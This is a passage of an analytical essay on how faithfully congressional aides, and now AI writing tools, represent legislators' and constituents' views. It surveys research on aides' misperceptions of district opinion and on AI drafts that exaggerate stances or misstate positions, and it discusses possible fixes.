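The researchers put two experiments into the survey to get closer to causes. The first was a list experiment, a way to ask about things people don't like to admit. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative and a staffer from the other party, and said how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The averages were 2.84 for the first half and 3.30 for the second, which implies that about 45% of aides would have counted the donor group.

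This is weak evidence on why aides misjudge their districts. The sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to nearly all. An aide may also learn something from a donor without the money playing any part, and the question was about policy, not what constituents want.

In the second experiment, aides imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied whether the letters supported the bill, whether they were worded alike, and whether the writers were constituents, members of a nonprofit citizens' group or employees of a large local company. Of the aides who read about employees, 62% called the letters very or somewhat representative of local opinion, even though one company's employees are hardly a cross-section of a district. The figures were 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for the citizens' group.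 Each group contained only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, but the gaps are large.

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, gives fuller results. On a four-point scale of how likely aides were to mention letters to the member, 20 letters scored almost a full point higher than two. Letters that were worded alike scored about half a point lower, because staff read the shared wording as a sign that the writers had made little effort. Wording is becoming a less reliable sign of effort now that a constituent can have a chatbot reword the campaign's text.

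Henderson and colleagues also used the 18 interviews to study how offices learn what people want. Offices seldom commission polls because they cost too much. Instead, they count messages, sometimes carefully. When Republicans tried to repeal Obamacare in 2017, one chief of staff's office distinguished between opponents of the bill who wanted to keep the law and opponents who thought the bill did not go far enough. A simple tally of letters for and against would have combined the two groups.

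On most bills, though, offices hear almost nothing, so staff ring people with a stake in the matter and ask for their views, a practice the researchers call "provoked petitioning". The people staff think to ring are mostly organised already, and interest groups are prominent among them. Aides know that their information is skewed. Only about four in ten thought the letters in the experiment were even somewhat representative.

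A more forgiving test is whether an office knows which side most of its constituents are on. For the doctoral dissertation *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, Abernathy (2015) surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014, mostly through the junior aides who handle the mail. Of the offices that gave an estimate, 59 of 73 picked the right side on stricter gun control, 47 of 67 on the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and 31 of 64 on a Republican budget plan, which is no better than chance. An office can pass this test and still badly misjudge the size of the majority, as most of the senior aides probably did on background checks.

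### Do representatives make the same mistakes?

If representatives judge their districts better than their aides do, aides add their own error whenever they write about local opinion. State politicians, at least, do not seem to judge much better than aides. In October 2014, about 1,800 state legislators and candidates estimated opinion in their own districts for *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017). To keep staff from answering, the researchers wrote to home addresses and personal email accounts where they could, and the online form closed if the person filling it in was not the candidate.

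| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants who have worked and paid taxes | 46% | 37% |
| Employers and insurers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
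| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On all seven issues, the politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Politicians who didn't know their constituents' views might guess that about half supported each policy, which would explain some of this pattern because they would underestimate support for popular policies. But such guessing can't explain all of it, because the estimate for an assault-rifle ban was well below half, and the estimate for legal status was further from half than the actual figure.

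Both parties made the error, but Republicans' error was larger, even when Broockman and Skovron compared politicians from the same district. Unlike the congressional aides, the state politicians tracked differences between districts quite closely. They gave higher estimates where support for a policy was higher, but their estimates were too low overall. Politicians may know their districts better than staff in Washington do, but the difference might also reflect the larger sample or the usually smaller size of state legislative districts.

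Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians overestimate how conservative their districts are because they generalise from the mail they receive. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to write to fellow Republicans.

Later research supports the finding better than the explanation. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of those in the analysis, 81% overestimated the public's conservatism on average. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. In the United States, politicians on the right had made larger errors than those on the left,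 but this was not consistently true in these four countries. Conservatives there were also mostly no more likely than liberals to have contacted a politician in the past year, except on pensions, so more contact from conservatives can't be the general cause.

A rival account puts more weight on projection. *When elites misperceive the public*, from the Niskanen Center, describes a 2024 paper in which the political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied unelected elites in the United States, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures. Those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about ten points, according to Baldwin, Becker and colleagues in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*. On this account, liberals also err, but in the other direction.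 The congressional survey fits a mixture of the two accounts. The aides' errors on Obamacare look almost entirely like projection, but on background checks even supporters of the policy underestimated support for it.

Some of the error may come from asking for a single number. When Canadian municipal politicians placed twenty tokens, each standing for 5% of residents, along a left-right scale, they overestimated residents' conservatism by about half as much as when they gave one average figure. Politicians may know their constituents as a collection of groups but be poor at summarizing them in a single figure. The same may be true of aides, though nobody seems to have tested them this way.

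These studies don't show whether staff mislead their bosses or share their mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked only aides, Broockman and Skovron asked only politicians, and Abernathy treated an aide's answer as the representative's own perception. Telling the two apart would require questioning both the aide and the representative in the same office. If they share a mistake, the representative's approval is no protection, because a false sentence about the district will look right to her too.

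### Who checks that a letter gives the member's view?

The best evidence on whether staff convey what the representative thinks is about procedure. In Abernathy's survey, 99 offices reported who does what with the mail. Legislative correspondents researched and drafted new replies in 89 of them, and members drafted replies in four. Members edited new replies in 26 offices and approved them in 42. In the other 57, if the aides' answers are right, a new reply could go out in the member's name without her approval.

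Senior staff usually approved the reply. The legislative director did so in 68 offices and the chief of staff in 60. According to work by the political scientist Barbara Romzek that Abernathy draws on, the chief of staff mainly checks whether a reply is politically acceptable, while the legislative director makes sure that it fits the member's stated positions. Romzek also found that junior staff work under close supervision and have little discretion, least of all with the mail. Many offices therefore already have someone whose job includes checking fidelity, but how often that person finds something wrong is unknown.

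LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* reports on a survey of staff from 26 offices. They described replies as a way to educate constituents about the member's positions and to keep them happy by acknowledging that they had written. Only the first purpose requires accuracy, and an aide who has both in mind may be tempted to express a little too much agreement with whoever wrote in.

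The same staff thought most mail had little value for policy. Junior aides called it uninformed, badly timed or unrelated to what the member was working on. That is hard to reconcile with the views of the senior aides in 2016, over 80% of whom rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to the advice they gave. Perhaps chiefs of staff value a weekly tally more than the people who compile it do. The senior aides may also have given the answer they knew was expected in a democracy.

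Abernathy's figures suggest that little of the mail reaches the member. Of the 90 offices that said who received their regular mail summary, only half sent it to the member. Only nine offices mentioned that their summaries showed how many people were for and against, though others may have included the writer's position in the issue's name. A promise that the member will keep the writer's views in mind may therefore be the most common inaccuracy in human-written replies, though few people would think of it as one.

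### Unequal replies

Field experiments give more direct evidence of what offices send. Researchers write to many legislators under invented names that suggest different ethnic groups, then compare the replies. Butler and Broockman's 2011 experiment on racial discrimination by state legislators is among the best known. Henderson and colleagues cite it with several later studies as evidence that representatives respond more to white constituents than to minority constituents, and add that district makeup does not explain the gap. In *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, Landgrave (2021) found that state legislative offices discriminated against Hispanics, but did so less when they believed their behaviour would become public.

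These experiments measure how an office treats people who write to it, not whether its replies state the member's position correctly. They also don't show who in the office was responsible. Landgrave rightly writes of "offices", since the email may have gone to the legislator, an aide or an intern. An aide who ignores letters signed with Hispanic names misrepresents a legislator who wants every letter answered. But if the legislator has let it be known that such letters can wait, the aide is carrying out those wishes faithfully and the legislator is at fault. A missing reply doesn't show which of these happened. Landgrave's result on publicity at least suggests that some of the discrimination is within the office's control.

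### How often do staff get the member wrong?

Nobody seems to know how faithfully human staff speak for representatives. None of these studies compares the letters an office sent with what the member thought, so there is no human error rate to compare with a model's. The existing evidence is indirect. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite research by Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan, who found that members of Congress who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than their own characteristics would predict. Aides therefore seem to influence the offices they work in. They also cite Michael Malbin's fieldwork from the 1970s, in which some aides were effective surrogates for their members while many others shaped legislation on their own initiative. Both findings concern what members do in Congress, and an aide can influence a member's position on a bill without misrepresenting her views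 to others.

A simple, direct test would be to show a member a hundred replies her office had sent and ask which sentences she would not have signed. Few members would have the time, and fewer would want the result on record. Their answers would also be less reliable because a member who let a letter go out under her name has a reason to say it was what she meant.

Staff may judge their representative's views more accurately than the district's, because the representative can correct their drafts. Aides who misjudge public opinion may never find out, which could explain why long service did not improve their guesses. But representatives can correct only the drafts they read, and errors in the rest may last for years if no one complains.

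### What an aide has that a model may lack

An aide in the same office hears the representative on the telephone, sees which arguments bore her and can ask her in person about the rent cap. Much of what he learns this way is never written down. He may leave out the word "proud" because he knows she regrets her vote, even if he can't point to a document that supports the choice. A model works from what it has been given. An office could narrow the gap by writing such things down, though it might not want a record of its member's private doubts.

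Aides have a less clear advantage over AI systems in memory. Senior staff in the 2016 survey had been with their member for five years on average, long enough to remember why an amendment failed and whom it annoyed. When they leave, the office loses what they remember but keeps any well-maintained record of the member's positions. A model can also search ten years of votes faster than a new legislative correspondent can.

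Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assume that congressional staff need a reputation for competence and loyalty to advance, and that even those who plan to leave need it, because ties to a member are valuable to a future lobbyist. An aide who invents a promise risks that reputation. A model has no career to lose, so the risk falls on whoever sent the draft. Still, having something at stake doesn't guarantee accuracy. Aides whose members faced close races had strong reason to know their districts, but mostly knew them no better than other aides did.

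Aides and AI models share some faults. An aide who doesn't know what people think tends to substitute his own opinion, and the models that Fulay and colleagues tested similarly drifted towards their default answers on contested questions. Both can mistake the party's position for the member's, or a well-organised group's views for the whole district's. Both might also treat constituents differently because of their names, although House staff who follow the rule against entering personal information would keep names out of the model's input.

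Errors may spread differently with AI systems than with human staff. On Obamacare, Democratic and Republican aides were wrong in opposite directions, so a mistake common in one party's offices was rare in the other's. If several hundred offices draft with the same two or three models, their letters could all lean the same way on an issue, and an aide comparing letters with a colleague in another office would see no discrepancy.

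## How does AI writing assistance change what an author seems to think?

To detect a slant that all AI drafts share, researchers have to compare the drafts with something the same person wrote without AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in five linked studies, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

The main study, run in June and July 2025, recruited 1,501 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. For each of three political propositions from a pool of 100, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, then listed their reasons as bullet points, then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) received either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The writers edited the AI paragraph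 until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain their view to someone.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, from how confident the writer seemed to how much the writer probably earned. Because both paragraphs came from the same person on the same subject, a systematic difference in their ratings measures drift. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI's, but including these cases did not change the results much.

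This measure uses the writer's own paragraph as the standard, which is a weakness because people often express their views badly. Someone who feels strongly about immigration may write a weak paragraph, and a firmer AI version would then be more faithful to their view. Röttger and colleagues therefore also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. So the models were not simply expressing people's views better than the writers could themselves.

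### Stronger, surer and less angry

| How the text or its writer seemed | Average change with AI (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Nobody would notice a shift of 4.5 points in a single letter, but an office sends thousands. Because the shift nearly always goes the same way, it doesn't cancel out, as one aide's exaggeration and another's caution might. The shift also encourages sentences like "I strongly support rent control", which overstated the representative's view of the cap.

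The change in tone can also misrepresent a legislator. If she is furious about a hospital closure, she may want her constituents to know it, and a friendly, hopeful letter would understate her position. Readers also thought AI-assisted writers were better educated and richer. Constituents can look up a representative's background, so they have less need to guess, but a politician known for plain speaking might not want to sound like a graduate.

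The three models changed how writers came across by almost the same amount, and what the writer gave them mattered much more. Across the 20 attributes scored from 0 to 100, the average shift in either direction was 10.5 points when the model got only the writer's numerical rating and 10.2 when it got bullet points containing the writer's reasons. When the model got the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if the instruction was to improve it and 4.8 if the instruction was to rewrite it.

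That is awkward for political offices, because notes are a natural starting point for a draft. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) assumed that politicians typically begin with a few key points, so they had models expand short summaries to create realistic AI text for training their detector. An office that asks a model to reword an approved form letter is closer to the full-paragraph condition and should see less drift.

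A model that isn't given the writer's view may instead make the writer seem more neutral. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Those who let it write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than people who had no AI. They had chosen to rely on it, so they may already have cared less about the question. But the contrast with the British writers makes sense, since a model can overstate a position it is given but tends to set out both sides when given only a topic. An aide who types only "reply to this email about the rent cap" might get a letter with no position in it.

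Limiting the model to light edits doesn't remove the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, under various instructions, including one to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. A version of Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which the researchers see as part of a move away from first-person writing. In a representative's letter, changing "I voted for the cap" to "the cap passed" would remove the information about how the representative voted.

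### Differences between authors shrink

AI also made the British writers seem more like one another. Readers' ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained about 18 points with AI, while those near the top gained fewer than three. Part of that difference may be chance, because a paragraph that ten readers happened to rate low would probably score higher with ten others, but this kind of chance wouldn't narrow the overall spread.

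Earlier experiments found the same thing in the text itself. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes how Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a model tuned on human feedback. Help from the tuned model made different authors' essays more alike, according to the research review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Human feedback may also cause the drift. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models sound well informed, confident and upbeat because the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that sound that way.

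Editing an AI draft restores some of the author's own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until the drafts sounded like them. The editing moved each draft towards the person's own style, but the results were still closer to the AI's style, and to other people's edited drafts, than to what the same person wrote unaided. Participants nevertheless rated the edited drafts as just as true to their style as their unaided writing. The study measured style with a program that compared texts written for different tasks, so the real gap may be smaller.

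Something similar may be happening in Congress. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed quickly between 2021 and 2025, including a rise in dashes, though it could not show that AI wrote any particular release. Uniform punctuation matters little, but if every member sounds equally sure of everything, voters lose one way of telling a member's convictions from the party line. This would most hurt the voters Mansbridge describes, who choose representatives for the kind of people they are.

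### Why do writers accept the drafts?

The British writers could have removed the drift, since they had been told to edit the text until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly by a few words. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said that it reflected their opinion better. Convenience can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

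Yet respondents disliked AI assistance making a writer's politics seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate how acceptable various changes would be on a scale from 0 to 100, and this change scored 35, while making the writing clearer scored 81.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how people can come to accept a draft that overstates their view. It found that people who write with AI stop asking what they think about a subject and start asking whether they agree with the AI's suggestion. Someone who mildly favours a rent cap can honestly agree with most of a paragraph that strongly favours one. Their agreement is decent evidence that the draft takes their side, but poor evidence that it matches the strength of their view. The same is presumably true when a representative approves a letter that an aide wrote without AI.

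Röttger and colleagues ran a second study, with 669 new writers, to test whether writers simply don't know that AI exaggerates. Some had to dismiss a warning before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Depending on the group, the warning described changes that people dislike, such as seeming more extreme, changes that people welcome, or both. None of the warnings had a detectable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. Each warning went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect. The warnings were also general, and writers might respond differently to a note that marks the specific sentence that overstates their view.

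### Two attempts at a fix

In a third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to prevent the models from exaggerating writers' opinions. They had 769 new writers supply bullet points, the type of input that had led to the most exaggeration, and recruited 2,543 readers to rate the results. Without any fix, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

The simple fix was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, a drop small enough to be chance (p = 0.08). Such an instruction may help a little, but an office that relies on it will still get exaggerated drafts.

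The other fix was to generate several drafts and pick the most faithful. The researchers trained two predictors on the ratings from the main study. Given an AI draft, one predicted where readers would place the writer on the scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). Given the writer's bullet points, the other predicted where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The model then produced ten drafts, and for each one the system calculated

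d = |A − 50| − |B − 50|

where A is the prediction for the draft and B the prediction for the writer's own paragraph. Since 50 is the neutral point, a positive d means that the draft sounds more extreme than the writer would have. The system chose the draft with the smallest value of w × |d|. It set the weight w at 0.688 for drafts that were too extreme and 0.448 for drafts that were too mild, because more writers had objected to sounding extreme.

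This reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 3.4, a cut of 54.6%. The formula compares only distances from the neutral point, so it would count a draft at 20 as a perfect match for a writer at 80, even though they are on opposite sides. This probably mattered little here because every draft came from the writer's own bullet points, but an office would also want to check that the two are on the same side.

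Writers preferred the less extreme drafts to their own paragraphs in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the fix. Choosing these drafts also removed about a quarter of the gain in confidence and in clarity, which writers liked. A writer who sounds sure also sounds as if they hold a strong view, so it is hard to make a draft seem less extreme without making it seem less confident. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little commercial reason to build less distorting assistants. A legislator's office might be a more willing customer, because the representative is answerable for what the letter says. But no single office has thousands of rated paragraphs to train such predictors on, so a supplier would have to provide the fix.

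### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies, in June 2026, tested whether these changes affect what readers do. In one, 802 readers played a game with real money. In each round they read a paragraph and could give its author any part of 20p. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple that amount and could send some back, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average. In the other study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did.

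Both effects were larger when the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. Where it had changed them most, the advantage was 2.49p in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Where it had changed them least, the trust advantage was only 0.58p and the persuasion advantage disappeared.

Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion itself brings the advantage, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Their measure averaged the changes on all 20 scaled attributes, of which informativeness shifted by far the most, and AI had the largest effects on paragraphs that were weak to begin with. Many of the high-distortion pairs therefore probably compared a competent AI paragraph with a poor human one, and readers may have been responding to better writing more than to overstated opinions. Either way, an office faces the same temptation, because the drafts that depart furthest from what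 the representative would have written may also be the ones that constituents find most convincing.

### Do newer models drift less?

The first three studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the work on the same scale with newer models and human readers. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.4, with AI readers instead. A model received a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote an argument from that position. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the instruction, read the argument and inferred the stance. The researchers did this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

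GPT-5.4 preserved strong stances at least 98% of the time. It preserved plain "agree" and "disagree" only about 14% of the time, and turned around 82% of these moderate stances into strong ones. The older GPT-4.1 did better overall, so newer models don't necessarily preserve stances better. Instructing GPT-5.4 to check its work helped slightly. Also letting it reason for longer helped much more, reducing the share of moderate stances it turned into strong ones to about 30%, though it then misread neutral arguments more often.

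These figures probably exaggerate what a human reader would see. An argument for a policy sounds firm unless it mentions reservations, and the AI reader seems quick to infer firmness. When Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI, most correctly judged the disagreement to be ordinary where the AI reader judged it strong. The test covered only one proposition, so it can't show how much of the 82% comes from the AI reader. Most constituents still read letters themselves rather than having a chatbot summarise them.

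Newer models may also shift expressed opinions towards a particular side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, polish social media posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Even when posts that switched sides were excluded, the edits moved expressed opinions in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly moved them the same way. Making posts clearer would not have this effect, since it would move posts for and against a proposal in opposite directions. Some of the shift may come from a general tendency towards positive wording, since Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

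If the same thing happens in letters, a legislator who supports gun control would sound more supportive than she is, and one who opposes it would sound less opposed. An average across all writers, like the 4.5 points in the British study, could hide such a difference.

There is some weak evidence of improvement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a reviewer who tried Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and found that it kept the author's intent well in everyday writing. That is one person's impression, and we can't conclude from it whether a stranger reading the text would have judged the author's views correctly.

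### How far does this apply to a representative's office?

Some differences between the British volunteers and a legislator's office suggest that drift will be smaller in the office. Aides write for a living, and AI changed good writing less than weak writing. Offices can also give the model approved letters to reword. A representative will often have firmer views than the volunteers, who wrote about randomly chosen subjects. However, the results held when the researchers excluded subjects on which people reported little knowledge, interest or confidence.

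A representative with moderate or qualified views may benefit less from these advantages. Models preserve strong stances well and tend to strengthen mild ones, so the drafts are likely to suit a party's most committed members better than a legislator who backed a rent cap with reservations. Giving the model her voting record may not help, since votes don't show how strongly she felt. None of these studies gave a model a politician's position record, so how much one would help is unknown.

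An office also has a reputation to protect, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more at stake might edit more carefully. The closest evidence comes from scientists, and it suggests that having a reputation among their peers didn't stop many experts from submitting AI judgements as their own. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, bars reviewers from using AI to generate their reviews, and senior colleagues can see reviewers' names. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the detector Pangram nevertheless classed 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. They compared human and AI reviews of the same papers and found that the AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and paid less attention to how clear and significant the research was. Lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which would account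 for part of the gap.

The British study differs from a representative's office mainly in who edits the AI draft and what the draft replaces. The volunteers checked statements of their own opinions, while in an office an aide usually has to judge whether "strongly" is right for the representative. Without AI, the constituent would usually have received the aide's words, not the representative's. The study therefore shows how far AI moves people from their own words, but not whether an AI-assisted letter is less faithful than one an aide would have written alone. Testing that would require a representative to answer a sample of letters herself, an aide to answer the same letters with and without AI, and constituents to judge all three sets blind.

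## How can a model misstate a representative's positions?

The drift that Röttger and colleagues measured was mostly in how strongly writers seemed to hold a view, not in which side they took. A draft can also get the substance wrong by giving the representative a position she has never taken, repeating one she has dropped, or treating as settled something she disputes. The evidence on such errors comes from laboratory tests in which researchers asked models where parties stood, how legislators would vote, or how particular people would answer a survey. These tests show what can go wrong in a draft, but none compared an office's letters with the representative's views, so how often such errors occur in real mail can only be inferred.

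### When the record is silent

If the file doesn't cover the subject of a letter, a model can fall back on what it learned in training, which for most legislators includes far more about the party than about the person. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this by asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where 15 parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Normally the model also received a short passage stating the party's position. The researchers then removed, blurred or otherwise altered the passage. Three other models judged the answers, and no human checked their judgments.

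In the German test, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position when it had no passage. Claude and Qwen nearly always reported that the evidence was missing, but then often answered from memory. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. However, the parties were prominent and the elections fell close to the end of the models' training data. A model would have far less to remember about a backbench legislator. An aide who asked for a finished letter might also get an answer from memory with no warning that evidence was missing, since a reply to a constituent would not normally include one.

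When passages were vague, the models failed to point this out in 39% of cases and added unsupported claims in 24%. Models apparently recognise missing information more easily than vague information, and politicians are often vague on purpose. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the answers to vague passages improved slightly for most parties. This fits the idea that the models had been filling gaps with what they associated with the party's name, though Peters and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not measure it directly.

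A model can misstate a position by drawing a plausible but wrong inference from related ones. Before the 2025 German election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, asked the chatbot Wahl.Chat whether the pro-market FDP thought new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Working from party manifestos, the chatbot noted that the FDP favoured climate-friendly heating and carbon trading, and inferred that the party might be opposed. But the FDP had agreed with the statement in an official questionnaire. The chatbot had conflated wanting cleaner heating with wanting to ban fossil-fuel heating. When the researchers asked for a yes or no, it answered "No" and repeated the same inference.

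Across five parties and 38 statements, Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases. Only about 5.5% were outright reversals. Most of the others were neutral answers where the party had taken a side, or the other way round. A rival chatbot, WAHLWEISE, differed in more than half of cases. Both chatbots ran on models that are now old, but the FDP error could easily recur with any legislator whose position on a bill doesn't follow from her general principles.

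Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the 19 studies that Wellyanto and colleagues cite. Their paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, bears on whether a fuller file would prevent such guesses, because it measures how much each kind of information improves a model's accuracy. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, so a model that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

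| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, party and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Those facts and answers to hundreds of other questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers made the models somewhat better at ranking people, but hardly any better at giving a particular person's answer. On average, the fully informed imitations were closer to those built from the 14 facts than to the real people. Using newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference. Correlations were lower on political questions than on other questions. However, the questions covered personality, reasoning and spending, among other things, and a representative's votes and letters on housing should predict her next housing letter much better than a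 personality test would.

### How well do models predict politicians?

Legislators' votes are public, so researchers can check a model's imitation of a legislator more easily than most other imitations. In *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024), a model played each of 432 members of the US House. It received a profile with the member's biography, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes, and considered each bill as a trustee, a delegate and a party follower before choosing a vote. The model predicted the votes of party leaders and relevant committee chairs first, then received those predictions before predicting everyone else's votes. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) puts the method's accuracy at 91.8%.

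That figure is probably a poor guide to how accurate letters would be. House members usually vote with their party, and the method gave the model a strong hint about the party line, but constituents often want to know where their representative departs from it. In *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with three small open models and used a score that gives yes and no votes equal weight. The method scored only 42 to 44 out of 100, and the models alone scored 27 or 28, which is worse than tossing a coin.

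Liu and colleagues did better by retrieving the five past records most relevant to the bill, having another model write out what those records implied about the legislator's stance, and adding information about which legislators voted alike. This raised the score to 56 with the best of the three models. These models are far weaker than those that offices can now use, so the gain from issue-specific evidence matters more than the absolute scores.

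Kreutner and colleagues also tested how well a small model could predict votes in the European Parliament from a member's name alone, and it did barely better than always predicting the most common vote. Adding the member's national party raised its score from 0.681 to 0.722, and adding everything else, from age to birthplace, raised it only to 0.728. A draft based only on a representative's name and party will therefore probably give the party's position.

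*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports the test closest to what an office would do. It used agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers, built from votes, speeches and other records from 2003 to 2023, and covered proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and early 2026. A model rated how well each party's press release represented each lawmaker, once from the old record and once from the lawmaker's own later speeches on the proposal. The two ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats but at only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

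Conservative lawmakers' views may vary more. Another possibility is that speakers on the right more often describe how things are, while those on the left more often say what should be done, and recommendations are easier to turn into positions. Gaps in the training data could also contribute. Because a model produced both ratings, some of the difference may come from how it read the speeches. Whatever the cause, an office can't assume that a tool that works well for one party's members will work equally well for another's.

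### Which way do the errors lean?

For several years, most tests found that models leaned left. Dormuth and colleagues put the 38 German statements to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, some of which would answer only when told to act as a human or a voter. On average, their answers agreed 76% to 79% with the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party, 47% with the centre-right CDU and 28% with the far-right AfD. These were the models' default answers, but an office asks for someone else's view. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a more worrying result for that use, from Bandaru and colleagues. When models debated each other, they converged on left-leaning positions even if the researchers had assigned them opposing identities.

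Newer results are more mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models would vote on US bills with how legislators voted. The models spanned almost the whole gap between the two parties, with GPT-5.4 among the most conservative. As a group, they were moderate on the issues that divide the parties but liberal on civil rights. Atkinson (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had Gemini 3 Flash recommend parties to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences. The model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to the nearest party, and almost never recommended the Left Party. Matching voters to parties is a different task from giving an opinion, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that the bias researchers find depends on the test they use.

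The risk to representatives may be better described as a pull towards the political mainstream than as a pull to the left. Kreutner and colleagues found that their best model predicted the votes of centre-left and liberal members most accurately and those of members at both political extremes of the Parliament least accurately. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports the highest accuracy for centrists, and better results for the far right than for the far left, which a simple left-wing bias would not explain. Peng and colleagues likewise found that their imitations were more accurate for Americans with moderate views.

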